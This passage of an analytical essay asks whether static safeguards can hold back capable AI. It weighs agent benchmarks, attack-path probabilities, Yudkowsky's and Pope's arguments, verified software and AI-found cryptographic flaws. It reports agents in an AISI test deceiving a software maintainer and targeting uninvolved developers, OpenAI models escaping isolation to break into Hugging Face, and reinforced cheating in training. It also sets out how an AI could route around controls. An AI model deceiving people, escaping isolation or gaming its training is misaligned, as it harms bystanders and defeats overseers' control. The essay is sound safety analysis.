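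Comparing tasks within one test avoids most of these problems. On the simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. It also completed every walking episode, as did all the other models. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six.

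None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. The laundry result fits the point about repeated effects, since cloth, unlike piano keys and abacus beads, doesn't respond the same way every time. But dishes are rigid, so something else must have caused the trouble with them, perhaps that a thin object is hard to grip and release in the right place.

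### How long the physical gap may last

GPT-6.2 Astra completed an average of 41.2% of trials across the 16 tasks in XDOF's test on real robots, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt. All 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had failed.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests. On the five tests tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but the XDOF result is consistent with its findings. Playground also found that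 robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

A physical attack usually takes several steps, and failing at any one of them can stop it. An attack that required three tasks in a row, each with a 41.2% success rate and no retries, would succeed about 7% of the time. At 80% per task, it would succeed about 51% of the time. A safeguard that depends on an AI's clumsiness could therefore lose much of its value within a few model releases.

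An AI that cannot carry a box may be able to hire someone who can, which turns a physical problem into a social one.

### Tasks whose results can be checked

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a broader explanation for results like these. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

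Zero Energy is verifiable, since a password is either right or wrong, while judging research proposals is not. One reason to expect such a gap is how companies train models. When a computer can check an answer, developers can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and reinforce whatever worked, but nobody can check millions of research proposals that way.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple version of this view. The test has eight open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by a group of 24 human experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

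These findings are compatible. *TasteVal* leaves the method open but scores the answer, so the model can check whether each experiment brought it closer. The rejected papers had no score. Hall and Myers found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that the newest models produced better study designs than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In both cases the models did well once someone had defined the problem, and whether the method was open-ended mattered less.

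Whether the gap is growing is less clear. The agents' rejected papers are a first result, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with better models. Each model's score for judging proposals is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, too much to show a trend. The answer also depends heavily on the measure. In *TasteVal*, the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores on the same tasks have doubled only about every 15 months.

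An AI can check much of its work in getting around a control, because the payment goes through or the door opens. Its weakness at choosing research questions is therefore little protection against such attacks. That weakness should help defenders more against plans whose success nobody can confirm for a long time, such as gradually winning over a regulator or keeping a theft hidden for years. Even then, an AI could break part of the plan into smaller goals that it can check.

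### Agents that targeted real people

In July 2026, AI agents acted outside a cyber range and tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block harmful requests.

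In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

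Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs faulty instructions had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI added that the faulty instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because in some runs an agent did the same even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

The incident shows that an open world gives agents more possible routes but also makes planning harder. The range didn't include a software maintainer, but the agents treated one as part of a route anyway. They also planned badly. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook two developers with no connection to the exercise for legitimate targets. An agent confined to a range can assume that every machine it finds belongs to the exercise, but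 once it reaches the internet, it has to work out which of millions of people and systems matter.

The failures are weak evidence that people are a reliable obstacle. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and most came from one sustained effort, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent tests of human judgement. The other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not available in July, might have planned better.

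AISI took an hour to contain the incident, but some of the agents' actions may have happened up to three days before the alert, since they took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Before the alert, the agents therefore had some of the freedom to experiment that they have on an unwatched range.

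### A protected site that differed from its plan

The security of a physical site is also hard to judge from its plans, as the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex showed. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the building that stored highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on its outer wall.

*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* (US Department of Energy Inspector General, 2012) reports that a camera that should have shown the protesters breaking in had been out of order for about six months, and that the site had a backlog of other broken security equipment. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers.

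None of this would have appeared on a plan of the site's fences, sensors and guard posts. A planner that relied on the drawings would have assumed a working camera and a prompt response to alarms, and so would have judged the route to the building much harder than it was. An EASI calculation based on the same drawings would have overestimated the guards' chance of stopping the intruders.

A site can also be harder to enter than its plan suggests. A guard may vary his round, or a manager may have fitted a lock that isn't on the plan. Attackers face the same uncertainty on networks, but they can often reduce it by querying a machine and reading its reply. An intruder can't query a fence to find out whether its camera works, so he has to watch the site for a long time, ask someone who works there or risk being seen.

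Y-12 is a single case, famous because its defences failed, so it cannot show how often protected sites differ from their plans. It does show that the difference can be large even at a site with armed guards and a great deal to protect. It also suggests that poor information does not always favour the defender. The site's managers relied on equipment that did not work, and the protesters benefited without needing to know which equipment it was.

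### Whom an open world hurts more

The openness of the physical and social world makes an attacker's plans unreliable, but it also prevents the defender from listing every route. AISI, for instance, did not foresee that its agents would turn to a stranger who maintained public software. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts the argument about planning AI and concludes from the differences above that success on networks will transfer poorly.

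The number of attempts the attacker gets largely determines which effect matters more. Suppose each idea has a 20% chance of working on a network but only a 2% chance in an open setting, where the attacker predicts badly. Assume also that the ideas succeed or fail independently and that the attacker never runs out of them.

| Attempts before someone stops the attacker | 20% chance each | 2% chance each |
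|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Bad predictions cut the attacker's chance to a tenth when it has one attempt, but they hardly protect the defender when it has a hundred. The assumption that the attacker never runs out of ideas is also much more realistic in an open setting. On a small network, the defender can close every link to the goal, and then even a thousand attempts will fail.

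Planning should therefore be the attacker's main problem when attempts are few, expensive or slow to produce a result. For example, a bank might telephone a named director before releasing a large payment. An AI could invent many stories to support the payment, but it would have to choose one without knowing how the director would react, and a suspicious director would probably end the attempt.

The defender's problem should matter most when attempts take little effort and nobody notices the failures. These conditions hold for an AI agent left running overnight with a list of forbidden websites. The list covers only the routes the company thought of, and the agent doesn't need to predict which other routes will work, because it can try them.

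It also matters whether the attacker's attempts are independent. If a hundred stories would all fail for the same reason, such as a director who never approves payments to new suppliers, the attacker effectively has one attempt. The director's approval is the social version of a cut, a step that every route must pass through. A defender who controls that step does not need to list the routes, and an open world gives the attacker more ways to reach it but no way around it. Outside a computer, though, it is hard to be sure that every route passes through the step. The company may have an account at another bank, or the director may have a deputy who can approve payments when she is away.

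Better models will probably help attackers more than defenders. A planner that predicts people and objects more accurately has a better chance of success with each idea, but listing every route gets no easier for defenders unless they also use AI to look for routes. In the table, raising the chance from 2% to 20% increases an attacker's overall chance tenfold with one attempt and about fivefold with ten. A defender who relies on the AI planning poorly needs to test how well each new model plans, even if the safeguard and the number of attempts stay the same.

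## Test the case against static safeguards

Defenders have to finish a static safeguard before the attack begins, so an attacker can study it before choosing a route. The defenders have to close every route because the attacker needs only one. On the pessimistic reading, this imbalance explains the intrusion results. It would hold for a bank or a laboratory as much as for a network, and it gets worse as AI makes it easier to search for open routes.

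### One open route is enough

Suppose there are 20 possible routes around a safeguard, and its builders had a 5% chance of leaving each one open. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are closed is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so there is a 64% chance that at least one is open. To bring that down to 5%, the builders would have to cut the chance of leaving each route open by a factor of about twenty, from 5% to about 0.26%.

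With the same numbers, an attacker who has to pick one route blind gets through 5% of the time. Choosing last, after inspecting every route or trying them all without being caught, raises that to 64%.

But mistakes are often not independent. One administrator may have configured several of the routes, or one program may control them all. The chance of an opening then depends on how many separate causes of error the 20 routes have.

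| Separate causes, each with a 5% chance of going wrong | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 1 | 5% |

In every row, one route is open on average. With a single cause, all 20 routes are open together 5% of the time and closed together the other 95%, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing last.

A pessimist who quotes the 64% therefore needs a reason to think the routes fail independently. Independence is more plausible in an open setting, where routes such as a second bank account and a director's deputy have little in common, than on a network that one team runs with one set of tools.

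### Layers with a shared weakness

The usual remedy for open routes is to put several safeguards in a row, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when the same weakness defeats them all. A shared cause of failure therefore hurts the defender when it links layers, although it helps when it links alternative routes.

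Even a rare shared weakness can outweigh everything else. Suppose a weakness that defeats all three layers is present 2% of the time, and that each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. Each must then fail for its own reasons in about 8.2% of the remaining cases, and the chance that all three fail is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about twenty times the independent figure. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower it from 2.05% to 2.00%.

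A company might filter the requests that reach its AI model, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, and filter the answers. If it built all three layers from the same collection of dangerous requests, a new dangerous request unlike any of those could pass all three.

### Yudkowsky's argument from computer security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made this point about layers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on AI safety, published it on 25 November 2017.

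The philanthropist suggests protecting a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. The professional asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places, then explains that an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will get the other five the same way. The professional would store only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

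Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might find one. He attributes the danger to the search more than to any hostility behind it, since anything that selects strongly for an outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined. He therefore thinks the lesson applies to AI. If an AI's search would hurt its developers by finding something, he thinks they should never run it and rely on having blocked everything it could find.

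Yudkowsky criticises defences that work only if the designer has imagined the right attacks, so people who cite him against static safeguards in general go further than he does. The scrambled password file is itself a static safeguard. He also recommends letting an AI use only methods that an operator has approved, which is safer than letting it use anything the operator hasn't forbidden. He accepts extra layers as a fallback, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand.

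The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats the problem as more serious when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. Builders of advanced AI are in this position, unlike builders of firewalls.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, heard Yudkowsky on a podcast and replied in March 2023 with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. In it, he put the risk of catastrophe at about 5% and argued that computer security is a poor model for AI.

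He argues in part that trained models behave unlike security systems. Swapping neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm to its performance, while swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Making a model larger tends to make it more robust, which is seldom true of a security system.

Pope's more important objection is that training has no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because no attacker is adapting to the method. Users do try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but he wrote that ChatGPT was not trying to trick itself.

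The two percentages measure different things. If each attack on a defence has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attacks will succeed, even if the attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. A developer who trains one AI with Pope's method takes the 1% risk once, however many actions the AI then performs.

Pope conceded that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and he wanted researchers to concentrate on not creating one. If he is right, static safeguards will seldom face an AI that is trying to get past them, but he gives no reason to expect them to stop one that is. A supporter of Yudkowsky can add that how developers train an AI determines whether it becomes an adversary, so they need to think like security engineers before any adversary exists.

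### A direct case

The dispute over analogies continued after 2023. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

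In this case the attacker was an AI and the isolation was one of its developer's controls, so the argument doesn't need an analogy between network attackers and AIs facing such controls. One case is enough to refute the claim that an AI would never get around a safeguard unless someone told it to. It can't show how often this would happen, because people hear about isolation failures but seldom about evaluations in which isolation held. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, so the case is weaker evidence about models in public use. Because the control was part of a computer network, the case provides little evidence about a bank's approvals or a laboratory's locked doors.

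The incident supports Yudkowsky's claim that a strong search can be dangerous without an enemy behind it. The models were trying to pass a difficult test, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. The Zero Energy result supports a narrower part of his argument, that a skilled search can find openings that experts missed. AISI had told those models to attack, so the result does not show that an AI would attack its own controls.

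The evidence for Pope's argument is mixed. He said that the pressure comes from users and not from the model, but he was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and this no longer holds for the agents of 2026. However, OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. This fits Pope's view that developers can explain such failures by what they reward. In the same essay, he advised developers not to reward AIs for bad actions, while admitting that this isn't easy. OpenAI identified the trend only when it reviewed the training after the incident.

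The results do not test Pope's central claim that ordinary training can usually give an AI good values. Testing it would require measuring how often trained models try to get around their controls when nobody asks them to, and Zero Energy cannot provide that measurement.

### Static safeguards or ordinary mistakes

A sceptic can object that the safeguards failed because somebody made a mistake, and that their being static had little to do with it. Zero Energy, for example, had a misconfigured router. After AISI's agents targeted real people in July, the institute said its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the agents' behaviour, according to CyberScoop, a cyber security news site.

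An older exercise with human attackers shows the same pattern. Testers from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, attacked a federal organization (CISA, 2024). They took over one part of the network completely but could not cross into the Windows part because they had no login details for it. In a parallel effort, they got into the Windows part another way, found unsecured administrator credentials, and took control of everything there. The boundary between the two parts held, but the testers got around it because of carelessness elsewhere.

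The pessimist can reply that open routes are mostly mistakes. All builders make mistakes, and a safeguard that never changes keeps them until somebody looks for them. They can also be hard to find. AISI reports that a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data on a misconfigured system. The attack needed five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

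The model found that attack for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. This supports the pessimist's case, because an attacker can afford the same search. But a defender can also run the search first and repair what it finds, without adding any active response.

The sceptic and the pessimist may both be right, because a failure can have two causes. Testers could separate the causes by repairing the mistake and running the same agent again. If the agent fails, the mistake was necessary for its success. They could then restore the mistake and add a team that can respond. If the team stops the agent, the lack of a response was necessary too. AISI has published neither comparison for Zero Energy, so the result can't show how much each cause contributed.

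### Whether published results favour successes

A successful break-in makes a better headline than a failed one. Suppose 200 organizations test AI agents against their safeguards, and the agents get past the safeguards at 10. If all 10 publish their results but only one in ten of the others does, readers will see 10 successes and 19 failures, which is a success rate of 34% when the true rate is 5%.

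The main testers of AI models do publish failures. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's tests on real products. AISI also compared seven models on The Last Ones, giving each a budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With larger budgets, the best single run completed 22 steps.

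Scoring can still make an attacker look more capable than it is. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges "at least once", which counts a challenge solved in one run out of many the same as one solved every time. This is a sensible measure of what an attacker with unlimited attempts could do, but it overstates the danger to a safeguard that allows only one attempt.

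Selection bias is a bigger problem with real incidents. Nobody reports that a safeguard held, which makes safeguards look weaker than they are, but some break-ins go unnoticed, which has the opposite effect. CISA's testers, for example, went undetected throughout the first phase of their exercise.

The pessimist can reasonably reply that the failures go out of date. The best run completed 22 steps in February, but by April a run had completed the whole attack. This supports the claim that an AI might find a route around safeguards and that its chances are improving. It doesn't support the argument's conclusion that an AI probably would, which requires an estimate of how many safeguards would fail. Neither a trend on one range nor a list of successes can provide that estimate.

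### From one small network to safeguards in general

Zero Energy had a narrow goal and a small network without cloud services, which AISI called "unusual today", according to Zorz. The agencies that tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, were similarly careful. After it completed a simulated attack on a range with a planted path, they limited their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that their conclusion also depended on someone directing the model and giving it initial access.

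If half of all hardened networks could withstand GPT-6.2 Astra, a test on a single network would still have a 50% chance of ending in a breach, no matter how many runs it included.

The pessimist can reply to the point about the narrow goal that an AI getting around a control often needs only a narrow success. One approved payment or one disabled monitor may be enough, without taking over the company. This is a strong reply because many safeguards exist to prevent a single act.

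The pessimist can also argue that a larger network has more routes. With 100 independent routes, each 5% likely to be open, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is open. This reply is weaker because it again assumes independence, and because the attacker still has to find the opening. That can take more attempts on a larger network, which raises the risk of detection if anyone is watching.

Neither reply provides evidence about safeguards outside computers, since none of these ranges included things like a locked door or a director who has to confirm a payment by telephone. The arithmetic of open routes applies to such safeguards too, but the tests don't show how many routes there are around them or how likely each one is to be open.

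## Test the case for static safeguards

A company can search its own network for attack paths, just as an attacker would, and remove the links those paths depend on before an attack begins. On the optimistic reading, this gives the defender the advantage. An attack needs a path, so once the defender has removed every path, an attacker gains nothing from planning well, knowing the defences or having unlimited attempts, even if nobody is monitoring the network.

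### Removing every path

In the example network, the two links into the database form a cut, so removing both reduces the intruder's chance of reaching it to zero. If the company removes only the link from the file server to the administrator's machine, it blocks the two longer routes, including the intruder's best one, but leaves the direct route from the web server, which has a 0.10 chance of success.

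Removing a link takes away an action that an intruder could use, but the company still has to be able to work afterwards. The link from the administrator's machine to the database may be the administrator's normal login. In that case the company could keep it and remove the link from the file server to the administrator's machine, along with the direct link. That also blocks every path. In all, six pairs of links would do so.

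A company that can afford only one repair has to choose carefully. The table gives the chance of success for an intruder who tries each available link once.

| Links removed | Chance of reaching the database |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Web server to database | 29% |
| File server to administrator's machine | 10% |
| Both | 0% |

Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, automated this choice. Their program starts with a list of possible repairs and their prices. A repair can cost less after its first use, since a patch that is expensive to commission may be cheap to install on a second machine. The program looks for the combination within budget that leaves the attacker's best plan least likely to succeed. It assumes the attacker sees the repairs before choosing a plan, as in a Stackelberg security game. The method is suited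 to planning static safeguards because it models only one round of repairs followed by one attack.

Finding the smallest complete set of repairs is hard on a large network, because one repair can remove many links in different places. Computer scientists call this the minimum hitting set problem. Each attack path is a set of actions, and the goal is to find the smallest group of actions that includes at least one from every path. With 40 possible repairs, there are more than a trillion combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

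Sheyner and Wing therefore used standard approximations. A common one is to repeatedly pick the repair that blocks the most remaining paths until none are left. Suppose there are six paths. Repair A blocks paths 1, 2 and 3, repair B blocks 4, 5 and 6, and repair C blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method picks C first because it blocks four paths, and then needs both A and B to block paths 3 and 6, although A and B alone would have been enough. This kind of approximation can make a company pay for unnecessary repairs, but the repairs it picks still block every path on the map.

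A bigger problem is that the attack graph can leave out paths. In the model company network that Sheyner and Wing analyzed, the only action every path depended on was a scan of the network through a misconfigured program. Updating that program would have removed every path from the graph. But the scan was essential only because, under the model's rules, the intruder had to scan before attacking a chat program on the target machine, since an outsider would not normally know it was there. An intruder who had learned about the chat program from a former employee could have skipped the scan, so the update would not have stopped them. Repairing the chat program would have been safer.

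Speicher and colleagues point out that defenders, too, often lack a full map of their own network. A scan from outside usually finds only part of the information needed to make one, and Sheyner and Wing warned that an administrator who relies on such a scan can miss important attacks.

### Searching before the attacker does

AI agents can search a real system without a complete map of it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used several models to look for mistakes in its own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a separate copy of the platform, which had the same defences but no real users or data. One model found a five-step path to other users' data for under £150. AISI fixed the fault behind that path and several others.

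The engineers tried three methods. Having a model read the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious faults. It also took the most human time, because an experienced engineer had to check the reports and found that many of the faults were minor or impossible to exploit. Letting an agent probe the copy on its own and having a security researcher guide a model step by step took more preparation, but both found the five-step path.

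The exercise also tested detection systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other login credentials. An organization that relied on the basic system could not have stopped this attack through active response, so finding and fixing the fault beforehand was very important.

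The same approach has worked on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine British government organizations spent a month using AI to search their published code. They made 407 findings for £13,000, or about £32 each. Some were already known and under control. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The centre added that people still had to check each report and fit the repairs into their normal work. An attacker can use a single fault without working through such a backlog.

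Neither exercise could measure how many openings the search had missed. In the earlier example, 20 independent routes had a 64% chance of at least one opening. If the defender finds and repairs nine openings in ten, that chance falls to about 10%. Whether that is low enough depends on how well the attacker searches. An attacker using the same model with the same budget will probably miss many of the same openings, but an attacker with a better model may find them.

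Zero Energy shows how quickly a clean test result can go out of date. If its builders had tested the network with GPT-5.6 Sol, every attack would have failed, and they might reasonably have concluded that it was secure. GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, got through in every completed run. A defender who relies on searching for weaknesses before attackers do has to search again whenever a stronger model appears, ideally before attackers can use it.

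Networks also change as people install programs, open accounts and make temporary exceptions that they forget to remove. Suppose each day's changes have a 0.1% chance of opening a new route. The chance that at least one route has opened is then 9% after 90 days and 31% after a year. The payment card industry's security standard, which Speicher and colleagues quote, requires a scan at least every quarter and after any significant change. In this example, weekly searches would keep the chance that a new route is open at any given time below 1%, provided that each search found every new route and someone closed it at once.

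### Four kinds of static safeguard

An attacker gains more by studying some static safeguards than others. The table follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so it applies to an attacker who has read the whole design.

| Kind | What the attacker can learn from the design | What the safeguard depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations and patches | Where openings are likely to remain | Defenders having found every opening |
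| Removed capabilities | What the agent would have to regain | There being no way to regain it |
| Mathematically verified software | Where the proof stops | The real system matching the proof's assumptions |
| Cryptography | Very little without the key | A mathematical problem staying hard |

Configurations and patches, such as firewall settings, access lists and repairs to known faults, make up most of the defences in networks like Zero Energy. Most of the evidence against static safeguards also comes from them.

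Removing a capability is a strong safeguard only if something reliable also prevents the agent from regaining it. An agent without the capability can't do the forbidden thing, however good its excuse, just as a shop assistant who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe. But an agent may later obtain what it wasn't given. The models on Zero Energy started without any login details and obtained them along the way.

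Software can sometimes provide that guarantee. seL4, the small core of an operating system, lets one program stop another or write to its memory only if the first holds a specific permission. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a mathematical proof that no program running on seL4 can gain more authority than the system's policy allows. If the policy gives the camera software no way to write to the flight controls, the camera software can never gain one, whatever code an attacker runs inside it.

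### A helicopter that testers could not take over

A program is mathematically verified when someone has proved that it behaves as its specification requires, and a computer has checked the proof. In a programme called HACMS, the US military research agency DARPA tested such software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, before the helicopter had the verified software, professional testers gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

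Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer around seL4. First they ran the old software unchanged on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split the old software into separate compartments with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the most important parts, such as those that handle communication with the ground, and left the old camera software in its own compartment because they expected it to contain faults.

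DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the testers had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them a foothold in the camera compartment, but even with full control of the camera system they could not get out. They had access to all the code and documentation, so they were much better informed than the agents on Zero Energy. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was flying with people on board. They took over some minor systems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

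The testers were human, and their failure is weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do in the same six weeks. The proofs are better evidence because they do not depend on the attacker's skill. If the assumptions hold, a cleverer attacker cannot break a proved property any more than a clever mathematician can find an even prime above 2. A skilled attacker would look instead for something that the proofs left out, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists several such things:

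- The secrecy proof did not cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes.
- The designers assumed that the cryptography was sound and that nobody could guess the key.
- They did not try to prevent radio jamming, or an attacker flooding the link to the ground station with messages.
- The networking and camera software had no proofs, so the design had to limit the harm they could do if an attacker took them over.
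- No single theorem covered the whole system. Engineers connected the proofs about its parts to its overall security by informal argument.

Some of these gaps are hard to close. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the secrecy proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, and that the model is known to omit some. Sison (2026) describes tests on common processors in which some timing channels could not be closed because the chips had no instruction for clearing the relevant parts. Researchers are still extending the proofs to cover timing.

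A proof can also be correct but cover too narrow a property. One HACMS component ensured that commands to the helicopter were authentic and in the right format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this guarantee protected only against malformed messages. An attacker who had taken over a legitimate sender could still have sent a well-formed command to fly into a hillside.

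Scale is another limit. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and the method works best when separating the parts of a system provides enough protection. It would not help with a requirement such as "the helicopter must choose sensible routes", which depends on how a large program behaves. But HACMS is the best evidence that static safeguards can keep a faulty camera away from the flight controls, because an informed attacker with a foothold and plenty of time did not get through.

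### HAWK and the standards that held

Cryptography has the longest record of withstanding attackers who know the design. Unlike verified software, it usually lacks a proof that the attacker must fail. Its security rests on the belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and people come to trust that belief as attempts to solve the problem fail.

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers and submitted it to NIST, the US standards agency. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but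 was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organize its work.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second would have needed about 585 years before the attack and would need under five minutes with it. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. No real system had used HAWK, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

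Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that two human cryptographers had already made progress towards the attack, and that one of them thought in hindsight that only a modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the attack showed a weakness in HAWK's particular design but did not break it completely.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM is used to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA is used to sign messages. Like HAWK, they rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems of the type these standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA with the new attack would take vastly more computing than with older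 attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions.

The result matters because it shows that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase security more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards. It also called for an urgent re-evaluation of its projections in light of what AI can now do.

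People understood HAWK's underlying problem less well than the lattice problems used in the two standards, which cryptographers have studied for longer. In May, NIST had said that a primary challenge was to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" more fully, according to a message quoted in the discussion of the *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

Long use does not guarantee that cryptography is secure, however. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are as old as the methods. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the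 US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had also said that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement identifies the affected methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. The findings are still a reason not to treat cryptography as permanently safe from a capable AI.

Cryptographers already plan for this. CIRG recommends using the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that people can replace a broken method quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break every method in a well-designed hybrid, and a single discovery is less likely to do that. Replacement still takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Replacing a method also doesn't protect encrypted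 messages that an attacker has already copied.

Software can also implement sound mathematics incorrectly. Before the HAWK result, Anthropic had used the same model to find errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. Those errors belong in the same category as configurations and patches. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to solve the hard mathematical problem.

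### Which controls on AI systems resemble the strong kinds

A company can build some controls on an AI agent from the stronger kinds of safeguard.

| Control | Nearest kind | What could still go wrong |
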